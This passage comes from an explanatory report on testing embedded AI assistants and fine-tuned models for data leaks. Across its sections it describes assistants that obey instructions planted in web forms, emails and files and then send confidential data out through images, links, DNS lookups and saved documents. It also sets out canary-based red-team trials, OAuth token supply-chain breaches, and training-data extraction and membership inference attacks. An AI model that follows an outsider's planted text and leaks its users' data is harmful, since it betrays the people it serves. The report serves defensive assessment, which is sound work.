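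The companies that found these flaws sell security products and benefit when a flaw sounds alarming. For most of the findings, the software vendor fixed the flaw, which is good evidence that it was real. PromptArmor's finding depends more on its own demonstration, because Atlassian acknowledged the report but sent nothing further during more than two months of follow-ups.

### Why fixes have not ended these leaks

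Image leaks are older than any of the products in the table. Zenity's *Zero click attacks when TTPs resurface across platforms* traces the technique to 18 June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a planted instruction could make a Bing agent leak data through an image. Vendors have since closed many individual leaks, but most of these fixes block a particular way in or out, and the model can still follow an outsider's text if it arrives another way. Redesigning the assistant so that such text can't direct its tools addresses the cause more directly.

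After each repair, an attacker therefore has to look for another route, sometimes a very similar one. Microsoft patched SearchLeak in early June 2026, and by 20 August Cato Networks, the security company behind ReLeak, had reported that an image could again carry data out of Copilot through Bing. Vulnerabilities involving public forms have also recurred. After ForcedLeak and before SalesBleed, the research company Capsule Security found that public forms could make agents leak data in both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026).

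New features also create new ways for data to leak. Copilot can now display images, save documents and run code, and ReLeak used all three. In the saved-document attack, Copilot wrote confidential data into a link inside the file, and the data leaked when one of Microsoft's background processes later opened the file. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes another chain of Copilot flaws, since patched, that leaked data through an HTML preview. Itay Ravia, whose team found EchoLeak, told The Hacker News in 2025 that such flaws were "endemic to RAG-based agents" and correctly predicted that more would appear.

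Vendors can reasonably reply that they repair these flaws centrally and before anyone is known to have exploited them. Central repair is an advantage over ordinary software, where customers may take months to install a patch. Microsoft fixed ReLeak on its own servers, so its customers did not have to do anything. Some evidence also supports the claim about exploitation. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that attackers did not get at sensitive user data through EchoLeak. Cato knows of no exploitation of ReLeak. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists another disclosure flaw in Copilot that Microsoft marked as not exploited and less likely to be exploited. The OECD's entry on the April flaws says that they "were exploited in practice", but an AI system wrote the entry and its summary describes only a discovery by researchers,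 so it is weak evidence of a real attack.

However, vendors can take weeks or months to fix a flaw. Salesforce took about six weeks to fix ForcedLeak. For ReLeak, Microsoft fixed the code flaw within about seven weeks of the report but took 12 to 16 weeks to fix the image flaw. The Rovo flaw that PromptArmor found was still unfixed when PromptArmor published it. Anyone else who found one of these flaws before it was fixed could have exploited it.

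Exploitation also becomes known only if somebody can notice it. In PromptArmor's test, a user who reopened the chat saw sensible suggestions about Jira tickets and no sign of the attack. RovoBlast left a log that resembled ordinary research. Large thefts often come to light because the thief tries to sell the data or demands a ransom, so the lack of known cases is some evidence that criminals aren't using these attacks on a large scale. It is much weaker evidence against a careful theft from one company. The vendors' record is a reason for the invented firm not to panic, but it doesn't replace a test, particularly since the vendor can't know how the firm has configured and connected its CRM.

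### Setting up the test

The firm first gets the vendor's written permission, because the assistant runs on servers shared with other customers and a test with planted instructions looks much like an attack. The permission should specify the accounts, the dates, the kinds of test and the person to call if something goes wrong. It should also cover the model supplier, which may have its own rules. The testers stay inside the firm's own tenant and do not try to reach another customer's data.

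Next, the firm sets up a test tenant, a separate copy of the CRM with no real clients in it. Its settings, permissions and connections should match those of the live tenant, or the result may not apply there. Vendors release features in stages, so the assessor also checks that the same assistant features are on in both. If the vendor doesn't offer test tenants, the firm can use a test account in the live tenant with access only to made-up records. This is riskier, because a salesperson could trigger a planted instruction with real data.

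The testers then plant canary records, such as an invented client with its own reference number. They put a different canary in each place the assistant can read, so that they can trace a leaked number to its source. They also put one in a record that the test account is not allowed to open. If that canary appears in the assistant's output, the permission checks have failed, which is a separate and probably worse problem.

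Before planting instructions, a tester asks the assistant directly about each canary that the account has permission to read. If the assistant can't find a canary when asked, its failure to leak that canary later isn't evidence that it resists planted instructions.

### Planting the instructions

The first instructions should be harmless. Dataconomy's *Salesforce Agentforce hit by Noma ForcedLeak exploit* (2025) recounts that Noma's researchers began testing Agentforce by asking it what colour red and yellow make. The agent answered "Orange", which showed that it would do things unrelated to sales. The invented firm puts a similar question in a web enquiry and has a test user ask the assistant to summarise it. If the summary reports that the enquirer asked about colours, the assistant has treated the text as data, but if the summary contains the answer, the assistant has probably followed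 an outsider's text as an instruction.

That result alone is not a leak, because the assistant has not sent private data anywhere. In the second stage, the planted text contains instructions for the assistant to find a canary and include it in a request to a server the firm has set up for the test. A specialist should write these instructions and keep them out of the general report, because instructions that work in the test can also be used in a real attack.

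The testers repeat this for every kind of content that the assistant reads. The inventory listed web enquiries and incoming emails for the CRM, but the CRM also connects to the calendar and the company document store, so the firm adds meeting invitations and files that outsiders have sent. It also adds web pages if the assistant can open them. Links that fill in the question box belong on the list too, and are easy to forget because they aren't stored in the CRM. Test users should ask questions that staff really ask, such as what is new with a client this week, since an attacker would rely on ordinary use.

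### Watching every way out

A tester who only looks at the screen would have missed SearchLeak, because the wrapping had replaced the image by the time the answer was complete. The firm's network logs aren't enough either, because they don't record requests that the vendor's servers make. The firm therefore needs its own test server and domain, and it watches the places listed in this table.

| Way out | Findings that used it | Where to watch |
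|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer | ForcedLeak, SearchLeak, ReLeak | The browser's record of requests, from the first word of the answer; the test server |
| Link in an answer | Reported for EchoLeak | The full address behind the link, whether or not anyone clicks |
| Web-browsing tool | Both Rovo findings | The test server |
| File that the assistant saves | ReLeak | The links inside the file; the test server, for several days |
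| Code that the assistant runs | ReLeak | The test server |
| DNS lookup | SalesBleed | The DNS log for the test domain |
| Email or record that the assistant writes | None of the seven | A test mailbox; the record's change history |

A request to the test server does not always mean a leak. For example, many companies use email security software that opens links to check them, and it might visit an address in a planted email. The testers therefore put the canary in a private record, separate from the planted instruction. If a request contains the canary, something has read that record and combined the canary with the attacker's address, which a link checker would not do.

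If the CRM blocks all unfamiliar sites, the test server will receive nothing, even if an attacker could get the data out through a site that the CRM trusts. The assessor should therefore check the sites listed in the application's CSP, which any browser can display. An expired domain on the list would be a flaw like ForcedLeak's. A site that fetches any address on request could be used as Bing was in SearchLeak, and Taler recommends looking for such sites. The assessor should report either problem to the vendor and not try to exploit it.

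### Repeating the trials

A model can respond differently to the same text, so one attempt tells the firm very little. Each trial starts in a new chat, so that earlier answers don't affect it. For each one, the testers record whether the model followed the planted instruction and whether the canary left. The invented firm runs 60 trials for each of three routes and gets these results:

| Where the instruction was (invented results) | Trials | Model followed it | Canary left |
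|---|---|---|---|
| Web enquiry | 60 | 21 | 0 |
| Incoming email | 60 | 6 | 0 |
| Meeting invitation | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The model followed the instructions in the web enquiry about a third of the time, and another control blocked the request each time. Counting only leaks would have made the three routes look equally safe. The firm is relying completely on the other control, which the histories of ForcedLeak and SalesBleed suggest is risky.

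A single confirmed leak is enough to act on, even if every other trial was clean. The testers stop, save the logs and report the flaw privately to the vendor. The firm also turns off the feature or connection responsible until the flaw is fixed, because a fix may take a long time.

### What 60 clean trials prove

If the chance of a leak in each trial is p, the chance of no leak in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no trial leaks, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance equals 5%. At any higher leak rate, the chance of n clean trials would be less than 5%. The bound is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 60 clean trials, 3/n gives 5%, and the exact bound is 4.9%.

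If the invented firm finds no leaks in 60 trials, it can be 95% confident that the tested attack succeeds no more than about 5% of the time. If the true rate were 5% and an attacker submitted 20 web enquiries, each of which the assistant read once, the chance of at least one leak would still be about 64%. To lower the bound to 1%, the firm would need about 300 trials without a leak, and for 0.1% it would need about 3,000. A script can run that many, but the model usage costs money.

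The bound applies to each route separately. If the firm had split 60 trials evenly among six kinds of content, each kind would have only ten trials and an exact bound of 26%.

The trials also have to be independent. If the testers use six wordings ten times each, and each wording either nearly always works or nearly always fails, the 60 trials give little more information than six would. The exact upper bound on the share of wordings that work would be 39%, even if the testers had picked the six at random. Using many wordings with a few repeats of each is better.

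### Why the bound fails against an attacker who adapts

Even a perfect set of trials measures only how often the testers' own instructions succeed. A real attacker tries an instruction, sees why it failed and changes it.

For example, suppose one wording in a thousand gets past the CRM's defences, and does so every time. If the firm tests 60 wordings at random, it has a 94% chance of finding no leak. Its bound of 5% would be correct, because the true rate across all wordings is only 0.1%. But an attacker who tries 3,000 wordings has about a 95% chance of finding one that works, and can then use it against every customer of the same CRM with a leak rate of 100%.

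The attacker can do all this searching out of sight, because anyone who can buy a subscription to the CRM can practise in their own tenant. The invented firm would see only the final version. The search is also getting easier. Cato used AI agents to look for weaknesses in Copilot and refine its attacks, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026). An attacker may also adapt during the attack. Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, describes a document that gave an outsider a live channel into a user's Copilot session, so the outsider could read each answer before deciding what to ask next.

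The firm can make its test more realistic by letting the testers adapt too. It can give a skilled tester, with or without AI tools, a fixed number of days to get one canary out by any permitted route. A result such as "a specialist failed in five days" is hard to express as a percentage, but it is closer to what the firm wants to know than a bound on how often a fixed set of instructions succeeds. The fixed set is still useful for comparison. If the firm repeats the same 60 trials after the vendor changes the model, and the model follows the instructions in the web enquiry 45 times instead of 21, it has become worse at resisting them, even if no canary gets out.

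The invented firm replaces "not yet tested" in the CRM's record with this entry: "Images: no leak in 60 trials by each of three routes, 20 November 2026, fixed wordings only. Model followed planted text from web enquiries and email." It leaves "Way out" as "Yes", because the trials have not shown that images cannot leak data. Email drafts are also a way out, since a salesperson might approve a reply with private data hidden in it.

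## Checking the vendor and the companies behind it

The invented firm's trials tested how the CRM's assistant responds to a planted instruction. The firm can't test what happens to an ordinary question after the CRM vendor passes it to another company, because it can't see that company's servers. For that, it relies on the vendor's statements, auditors and the contract, and the assessor has to decide how far to trust each.

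### Following one record

Suppose a salesperson has noted in the CRM that a client will pay a large invoice late because its finance director is on sick leave. A colleague asks the assistant what is new with the client, and the assistant retrieves the note.

The note is first stored in the vendor's database, and the vendor may keep a second copy in the search index that the assistant uses. Many customers may share one index, with each entry labeled by customer. This design can work, but one mistake in the filter that checks those labels could show the note to another customer. The assessor needs to find out which parts of the system the firm shares with other customers, how soon a deleted note leaves the index, and which of the vendor's staff can open the note.

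The note then goes to the model as part of the prompt. The assessor needs to know not only the model's name but also who operates it and in which country. A detailed subprocessor list helps with this. Microsoft's, for example, gives the product each company works on, what the company does and where it processes data. The firm could not tell from a list of names alone whether a company receives client notes or only helps with the vendor's billing.

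A user's prompts may be stored in several places. Besides the chat history, the vendor may keep them in logs for diagnosing faults, and the model supplier may hold them for a while to look for misuse, in which case its staff might read some of them. Each copy can have a different retention period. A vendor that advertises "zero retention" may mean only that the model supplier stores no prompts, while the vendor itself keeps them all. Customers can set some of these periods. Microsoft, for example, lets administrators choose how long it keeps Copilot conversations.

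Training matters most because the firm can't reverse it by deleting the note later. A promise about training may cover only some models or data. Microsoft, for example, states that it does not use stored Copilot conversations to train foundation models. If the CRM vendor made the same promise, the assessor would still ask about the vendor's smaller models, such as one that ranks search results. The assessor would also ask about answers that users rate with a thumbs-up button, because vendors sometimes treat that feedback separately.

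### Suppliers that hold keys

A supplier that holds an OAuth token for the CRM can also expose the note, even if its model works correctly. A token generally works for whoever has it, so a thief who copies one from the supplier can read whatever the supplier could.

This happened on a large scale in August 2025. Drift is an AI chatbot for company websites, sold by the sales software firm Salesloft, and many customers had connected it to their Salesforce CRM. According to Salesloft's findings, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, attackers had access to the company's GitHub account, where its developers kept code, at some point between March and June. They later got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' connections.

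Attackers exported large amounts of data from Salesforce customers between 8 and 18 August and searched it for passwords and cloud access keys, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's threat researchers. The attackers did not need a flaw in Salesforce. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

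Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies, was one of the victims. It searched the stolen support cases and found 104 of its API tokens, which let programs use its services. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Whatever its suppliers do, a customer can reduce this kind of damage by keeping passwords and keys out of the CRM.

Customers learned about the theft slowly. On 20 August Salesloft announced a "security issue" and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but gave no sign that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Cloudflare heard about the breach on 23 August and told its own affected customers on 2 September (BeyondMachines), 16 days after the theft from Cloudflare had ended. On 28 August Larsen and colleagues extended their warning to every service connected to Drift, because the attackers had also read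 email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. A customer that had checked only Salesforce would then have had to check its other connected services.

If a customer had sent Salesloft a questionnaire in July 2025, the company could have honestly answered that it knew of no breach, although attackers had already been in its GitHub account. CyberScoop noted that even after Salesloft published its findings, it had not explained how the attackers got into that account or why the tokens were in the cloud environment. Without those answers, customers could not tell whether the same thing might happen again.

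The second breach reached its victims through Context.ai, a company they may never have heard of. It offered an AI office suite whose agents could act in users' other applications. Trend Micro traces the intrusion to a malware infection at Context.ai in about February 2026. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the company stopped an intruder in March, hired investigators and told one customer. In April it learned, partly from the hosting company Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. One token belonged to a Vercel employee who had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

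According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and moved through internal systems to reach customers' environment variables, the settings that programs load when they run. Vercel calls these variables "non-sensitive" because of how they were stored, but some could contain passwords or signing keys, and Vercel told customers to replace any that did. It has not said how many customers were affected in total, only that the attack affected "a limited subset" of customers and a small number of accounts found later. The stolen Context.ai access may have affected hundreds of users at many other organisations. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

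Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, so in an ordinary supplier review it would have had no contract to read and nobody to send a questionnaire to. A setting that required approval before staff connected outside applications could have stopped the employee's grant. Context.ai makes this point about Vercel's configuration and has an obvious interest in sharing the blame, but Vercel could have controlled that setting. The invented firm can check its own setting while it reviews its OAuth grants. It should also ask its vendors about theirs, because in this breach it would have been in the same position as Vercel's customers, two companies away from the malware.

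### When separate accounts share a service

Vendors often describe their customers' data as "logically separated", meaning that software keeps customers apart on shared machines. Security researchers at Check Point showed in September 2026 how this can fail in an AI product. ChatGPT runs each user's code in a container, a small isolated environment. Containers belonging to different accounts could not connect to each other, but they could all reach the same internal service, which supplied software packages.

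TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes the researchers' account of the flaw. The service let a container attach notes to a package, and a container from another account could read them moments later. An attacker could leave instructions in the notes, then get the victim to use a prompt or shared conversation that told ChatGPT to look for them. ChatGPT would follow the instructions with the victim's permissions and leave the results in the notes. In Check Point's demonstration, it fetched email from the victim's connected Gmail account while answering an ordinary question.

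OpenAI confirmed that it had taken the service out of use. Check Point demonstrated the flaw between accounts in a test, which doesn't show that anyone used it against customers. However, according to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), Check Point said the same shared service was also behind the later break-in at Hugging Face.

An assessor would do better to ask what customers share, including search indexes, caches and package stores, and whether one customer can leave anything there for another to read. Asking only whether containers could contact each other would have brought a reassuring answer, because the rule against it was apparently in force. The firm can do a little of this testing itself by planting a canary in one test tenant and asking for it in another. That might catch a faulty search filter, but it would almost certainly have missed notes attached to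 a software package. To find flaws like that, the firm depends on specialists with more time and, ideally, the vendor's cooperation.

It was also the second such finding that year. In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) described a hidden route from the isolated environment to the public internet. A single malicious prompt could send out a user's messages and files through it.

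### How a new supplier arrives by default

In January 2026, Microsoft turned on Anthropic's models in Copilot, which added a new supplier to a product that customers might already have checked. The change had mixed effects for those customers.

Customers had been able to choose Anthropic's models since September 2025, but they had to opt in and accept Anthropic's own terms. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants* (2025) quotes Microsoft's warning at the time that data sent to the models left its managed environments and audit controls, and that its data protection agreement did not apply. In January, Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor, and Microsoft brought the models under its own product terms and data protection agreement. This gave better legal protection to customers who had already opted in, but it also meant that a new company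 was processing the data of customers who had the models turned on by default.

According to Microsoft's documentation, the new setting appeared on 8 December 2025 and took effect on 7 January 2026. Administrators had 30 days to refuse, including the Christmas holidays. Microsoft introduced the change gradually and expected to finish by the end of February, so a customer could not tell from the effective date alone whether the models were already available in its account.

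The contract changed more than the place where data was processed. Berry (2026), in *Data Risks*, noted that Copilot would still send data to Anthropic's data centres, mostly on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Microsoft also excluded the models from its commitments to process data within particular countries. A European customer's record that the models were off could also become outdated. itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* reproduces the later notice about Excel and PowerPoint, under which processing outside the EU Data Boundary would begin on 4 May for customers who kept the "on" default.

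Exceptions can appear in the documentation as well as in the contract. By June, Microsoft was applying its usual terms to Anthropic's models unless they were labelled "Preview models with Data Retention". In a July notice about OpenAI, Microsoft promised its usual data protection "except as otherwise disclosed" in its online documentation. An assessor who reads only the signed agreement could miss a change in data retention.

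A quarterly comparison of subprocessor lists, like the invented firm's, can also be too slow. ChangePilot dates OpenAI's addition to Microsoft's list to 23 June 2026, 31 days before the setting turned on automatically, so the firm could easily have missed the whole period for refusing in advance. Microsoft lets customers subscribe to changes in its list. The firm should subscribe wherever a vendor offers this, and keep the quarterly comparison for the other vendors.

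### What each kind of evidence proves

A vendor can answer the assessor's questions with several kinds of evidence, and they are not interchangeable.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire answer | What the vendor was willing to state on that date | Whether the statement is true, and whether the person who wrote it knew |
| Certificate or audit report | An outside auditor checked certain controls, within a stated scope | Whether the scope includes the assistant and its model supplier |
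| Contract term | The vendor has accepted a duty, and the customer may have a claim if it fails | Whether the vendor does what it promised |
| Test report | Named testers tried particular attacks on a particular version | Later versions and routes they didn't try |
| Customer's own test | How the customer's own configuration behaved on that day | Anything the customer can't see, including logs, training and staff access |

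A SOC 2 report is a common type of audit report on a service company's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period, often six months or a year. Either type can exclude the vendor's suppliers, so the CRM vendor might hand over a clean report even though the auditor never examined the company that runs the model. The assessor should look for the system description and the list of excluded suppliers before reading the results.

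Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, shows that a company has a working process for identifying and handling AI risks, but not that the CRM's assistant resists a planted instruction. A certificate may also cover only some of a company's products. Context.ai said that its business product ran on separate systems and that the breach did not affect it, so a certificate for that product would not have helped someone who had signed up for the office suite.

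For retention and training, the best evidence a customer can usually get is a contract term, preferably with an audit that covers the same promise. The customer can't search the supplier's logs, and a canary's failure to reappear in a model's answers does not prove that nobody trained on it. For leaks through the assistant, a recent test is better evidence than any promise. Tenant separation needs both a promise and a test, because the customer can test only a small part of it.

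### What the standard questionnaires ask

An older security questionnaire might cover passwords, encryption and backups in detail but have no question about whether the product contains a model. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, first published in July 2025, set out 243 control objectives in 18 areas, with a questionnaire for vendors. The objectives include keeping an inventory of suppliers, agreeing who is responsible for each control, and checking a model's inputs and outputs.

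The matrix also separates the company that provides a model from the company that builds an application on it. This suits embedded assistants because the CRM vendor can answer for the search index and the permissions, but only the model supplier knows how it protects its own logs. If the CRM vendor answers "not applicable" to the questions about models because it doesn't make one, the assessor should ask who can answer them.

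The matrix's weakness for this purpose is that a vendor can answer for a whole service, while the risk often comes from one feature. The CRM vendor could truthfully confirm that it assesses its model suppliers without mentioning that its record summaries have used a new supplier since August. The matrix is also long, and the invented firm would have 9,234 answers to read if it put all 243 objectives to the vendors of its 38 applications with assistants.

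*Maturing Your AI Vendor Security Assessment Process* (Mannepalli, 2025) recommends keeping a large pool of questions but asking each vendor only the few whose answers could change the decision to use the product. This seems right. The firm can accept a vendor's existing answers to the standard questionnaire for ordinary matters and spend its effort on the questions below.

| Question | Sufficient answer | Evasive answer |
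|---|---|---|
| Which companies' models process our data in this feature, and who runs them? | The name of each supplier and host, feature by feature | "We work with leading AI partners." |
| How long does each company keep our prompts, answers and logs? | A number of days for every copy, including backups and misuse checks | "Only as long as necessary." |
| Does anyone train any model on our data? | A contract term covering the vendor, its suppliers and user feedback, with any exceptions listed | "We never train public models on your data." |
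| Where does the model run, and where are its logs? | A country or region for each, including at busy times | "Your data is stored in the EU." |
| Who can read our prompts, and when? | Particular roles, an approval step and a record of each access | "Authorised personnel only." |
| What do customers share, and how do you keep them apart? | A list of shared services, and a recent test between two accounts | "Tenants are logically separated." |
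| How will you tell us about a new supplier or model? | A fixed notice period, and a setting that stays off until we agree | "We update our list from time to time." |
| Where do you keep tokens for our other systems, and how fast can you cancel them all? | A protected store separate from the code, and a time measured in a drill | "We use industry-standard OAuth." |
| Can your staff connect outside AI tools to work accounts without approval? | No, and the name of the setting that prevents it | "All staff complete security training." |
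| If attackers may have reached our data, when will you tell us? | A number of hours from first suspicion, for suppliers' breaches too | "In line with applicable law." |
| Who last tried to make this assistant leak data, and what did they find? | A dated report naming the version, the routes tested and anything unfixed | "We carry out regular penetration tests." |

Many evasive answers could be true. A vendor can accurately say "Your data is stored in the EU" while the model processes it somewhere else. The salesperson may also not know the answer, so it is worth asking again and requesting someone who does. If the second answer is no better, the assessor should record the answer as unknown.

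### What vendors can reasonably refuse

Vendors reasonably object that full disclosure would help attackers. A precise account of filters, trusted sites and internal services would save an attacker a lot of searching. Check Point's researchers had to find the shared package service themselves, and a public diagram of ChatGPT's internals might have led an attacker to it first. Criminals could even use a list of suppliers to choose which companies to break into.

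But the objection applies to only some of the questions. An attacker gains very little from learning that a vendor deletes prompts after 30 days or that a contract forbids training. For more sensitive matters, the vendor can share a test report under a confidentiality agreement, or have an independent tester confirm what was tested without publishing the method. Salesloft's customers needed to know quickly that someone had stolen the tokens, and telling them would have given the attackers no new information.

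The other difficulty is bargaining power. A vendor with tens of thousands of customers can't negotiate a separate agreement with each, and answering every customer's own questionnaire takes staff away from other security work. Redress Compliance, a software contract consultancy, lists terms that buyers can request from Microsoft, including a written promise not to train on their data, retention periods stated in numbers and a right to object to new subprocessors. It describes them as "routine on enterprise paper and absent by default". Redress sells help with such negotiations, so it has a reason to stress the difference. If it is right, a company of 30 people that accepts the standard terms gets less protection than a large one using the same software.

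Small customers can still compare published terms before they buy, and vendors can make this easier by publishing one set of answers for everyone. Customers can also limit what they put into the application and what they connect to it, which may protect them more than a good contract. Cloudflare, a large company with considerable security expertise, still lost data through Drift. It wrote afterwards that it was responsible for its choice of tools.

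The invented firm has enough bargaining power to meet with its CRM vendor but not to rewrite the contract. The vendor gives sufficient answers to eight of the 11 questions. For the other three, it does not know how long its newest model supplier keeps prompts, describes tenants only as "logically separated", and offers 14 days' notice of new suppliers but no right to refuse them. The assessor records the retention period and tenant separation as "unknown" and the notice period as "14 days, cannot refuse". For each of the other eight answers, the assessor records whether it rests on a contract, an audit, a test or only the vendor's statement.

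## Measuring what a fine-tuned model reveals of its training data

The invented firm has to rely on its CRM vendor's assurance that nobody trains a model on its client notes. It can test its own help-desk model far more thoroughly, because it has the 40,000 tickets, the adapter and the base model. Those tickets still contain passwords and health details, and most of the technicians who use the model do not have access to the HR tickets among them. The firm needs to find out how much of this material a user can extract from the model.

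### Why fine-tuning leaves records in the weights

Training adjusts a model's weights to make the training text more probable. General patterns are enough to predict most of a support ticket, such as the words that follow "Have you tried turning it off and". But no general pattern predicts a colleague's temporary password, so training can make those characters more probable only by storing something specific to them. Each further pass over the same ticket strengthens what the model has stored.

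This happens less in pre-training, the original training of a foundation model. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Data Privacy* that developers typically use each piece of pre-training data only once, among a vast variety of other text. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, and teams often train on them several times. These datasets also tend to contain the records an organisation most wants to keep private.

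### What counts as a leak

The most obvious leak is verbatim extraction, where someone gets the model to reproduce training text exactly. A stolen password is useful only if it is reproduced exactly or almost exactly. Health details can also leak through paraphrase. An output that mentions a certain employee has been away since an operation in March discloses what was in the HR ticket, whatever the wording.

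Membership inference means working out whether a record that someone already has, or has guessed, was in the training data. It works because a model usually gives its training text a higher probability than similar text from elsewhere. Suppose a manager suspects that an employee has filed an HR ticket complaining about them. The manager could write out the likely complaint and compare its probability with those of similar complaints about other people. The model would produce no confidential text, but the manager might still learn that the complaint exists. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show.

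Du and colleagues report that, in careful tests, membership inference does no better than guessing on pre-training data but is much more effective on fine-tuning data.

### The Enron experiment

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, measured verbatim extraction from two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B. They fine-tuned both with LoRA, the method the invented firm uses, on staff emails made public after the collapse of Enron, an American energy company. The training data held 14,500 ordinary emails and 2,000 target emails that each contained a phone number. Of the targets, 1,000 appeared once, and the other 1,000 were split into four groups of 250 that appeared two, three, four or five times.

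After training, the researchers gave each model the text that came before a phone number and let it continue, always taking the most probable next token. They counted an attempt as successful only if every digit was correct.

| Phone numbers recovered from | Email appeared once | Twice | Three times | Four times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
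| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

The models also assigned the correct answer a higher probability in about 91% of random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. An attacker could therefore use these probabilities to discard many of the wrong numbers without calling them.

These rates are alarming, but the attacker had a large advantage: the exact text that came before each number. An outsider would rarely have that text, but a technician with part of an old email thread might, and so might anyone who knows the standard wording of the help desk's replies.

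The results also don't show how many numbers the same models could have produced before fine-tuning. Enron's emails have been public for over 20 years, so the base models may already have trained on some of them. The models could also have copied a number from earlier in the same email.

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (Wang and Asokan, 2026) does compare a fine-tuned model with its base model, although it studies a different type of model, which can fill gaps using the text on both sides. An 8-billion-parameter model of this type recovered 1.4% of masked email addresses and 0.3% of phone numbers before fine-tuning on 10,000 Enron messages, and 40.5% and 28.9% afterwards. Fine-tuning clearly caused most of that leakage, and it probably caused much of the leakage in Al Sahili and colleagues' experiment too.

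### Larger models and less informed attackers

Companies often fine-tune models much larger than the two in the Enron experiment. Wang and Asokan also tested Llama-2-7B, an ordinary model that generates text from left to right, and recovered 35.9% of email addresses from the preceding text. When they generated 16 candidates for each address and chose the one that best fitted the text on both sides, the figure rose by 14 percentage points.

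Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) tested models with up to 70 billion parameters in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*. They planted medical records in the training data, some of them ten times, and asked the models to continue each record. Larger models generally memorised more than smaller ones. LoRA reduced memorisation by up to a factor of ten compared with changing all the weights, with little loss of accuracy, but did not eliminate it. In their tests of ordinary training on one combined dataset, even the lowest memorisation rate was more than ten times the rate before fine-tuning.

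By contrast, Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, found almost no copying of training text by GPT-2 models fine-tuned with LoRA, even when each training example appeared 20 times. But they had the models generate text without a prompt, then searched 1,000 samples for training text. An attacker who has the beginning of a particular record can prompt the model with it, and a low result from unprompted generation is weak evidence of how much that attacker could extract.

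*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studied names that appeared in the text a model read but not in the answers it learned to write. For example, a model read a hospital's reports, which contained patients' names, and learned to write follow-up plans. Fine-tuning often increased the number of names that small models reproduced, but not consistently in models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. How often a name appeared in the data explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model reproduced it. The researchers suspect that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more. Repetition is therefore a warning sign, but checking for it can't replace testing the firm's own model and data.

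An attacker may also know only a few scattered facts. *Fragments to Facts* (Rosenblatt, Han et al., 2025) tested attackers who knew some medical terms from a patient's record and had to judge whether the record contained another term. The simplest attack compared the term's probability in the fine-tuned model with its probability in a similar model that had not trained on the record. On Qwen-2-7B, it identified 9.5% of the true terms while wrongly accepting 2% of the false ones. Fine-tuning with LoRA reduced the leakage only modestly.

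That is a weak attack on any one patient, but it could be useful to someone checking thousands. Replacing three quarters of the known facts with wrong ones hardly changed the results for a model that had gone through the data once. The method may therefore partly be detecting that a condition appears somewhere in the training data, which is less revealing than linking it to one patient.

### Why a match needs a control

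Reproducing a sentence from the training data does not by itself prove that a model memorized it. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a deliberately extreme example, in which a tester asks a model to repeat a training sentence given in the prompt. The model does so, but it would repeat an unfamiliar sentence just as well.

More serious tests can fail for the same reason. One published method searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a given sentence, and success counts as evidence of memorisation. It works for a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But Cooper and colleagues also made it work on Llama 2 13B for a line the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model was trained.

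Short secrets are especially easy to misjudge. Cooper and colleagues gave a model with 32 billion parameters the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 later passages that it could not have trained on. The model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages, but the later passages implied a false-positive rate of 1.84%, about a quarter as high. For the next 50 tokens, the model's rate was 0.74% and the implied false-positive rate only 0.04%.

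The same problem appears in Szep and colleagues' results on made-up financial documents. Their fine-tuned model reproduced 3,601 names, but the base model had produced 3,402 before fine-tuning, so the raw count overstates the leak. A model could also guess some phone numbers and email addresses, because coworkers' phone numbers may differ only in the last few digits and many email addresses follow from a person's name.

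Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a formal test. The tester needs a set of controls, which are records like the suspected one in every relevant way except that the model has not trained on them. Each record gets a score, such as the probability that the model gives to the secret part. With N controls, the test calculates:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the suspected record) / (N + 1)

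If the model never trained on the suspected record, the record's score should be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so a p of 1% or less would occur at most 1% of the time. With N controls, the smallest possible p is 1/(N + 1), so reaching 1% requires at least 99 controls. A high p doesn't rule out that the model memorized the record, since a different question might reveal it.

### Running the test

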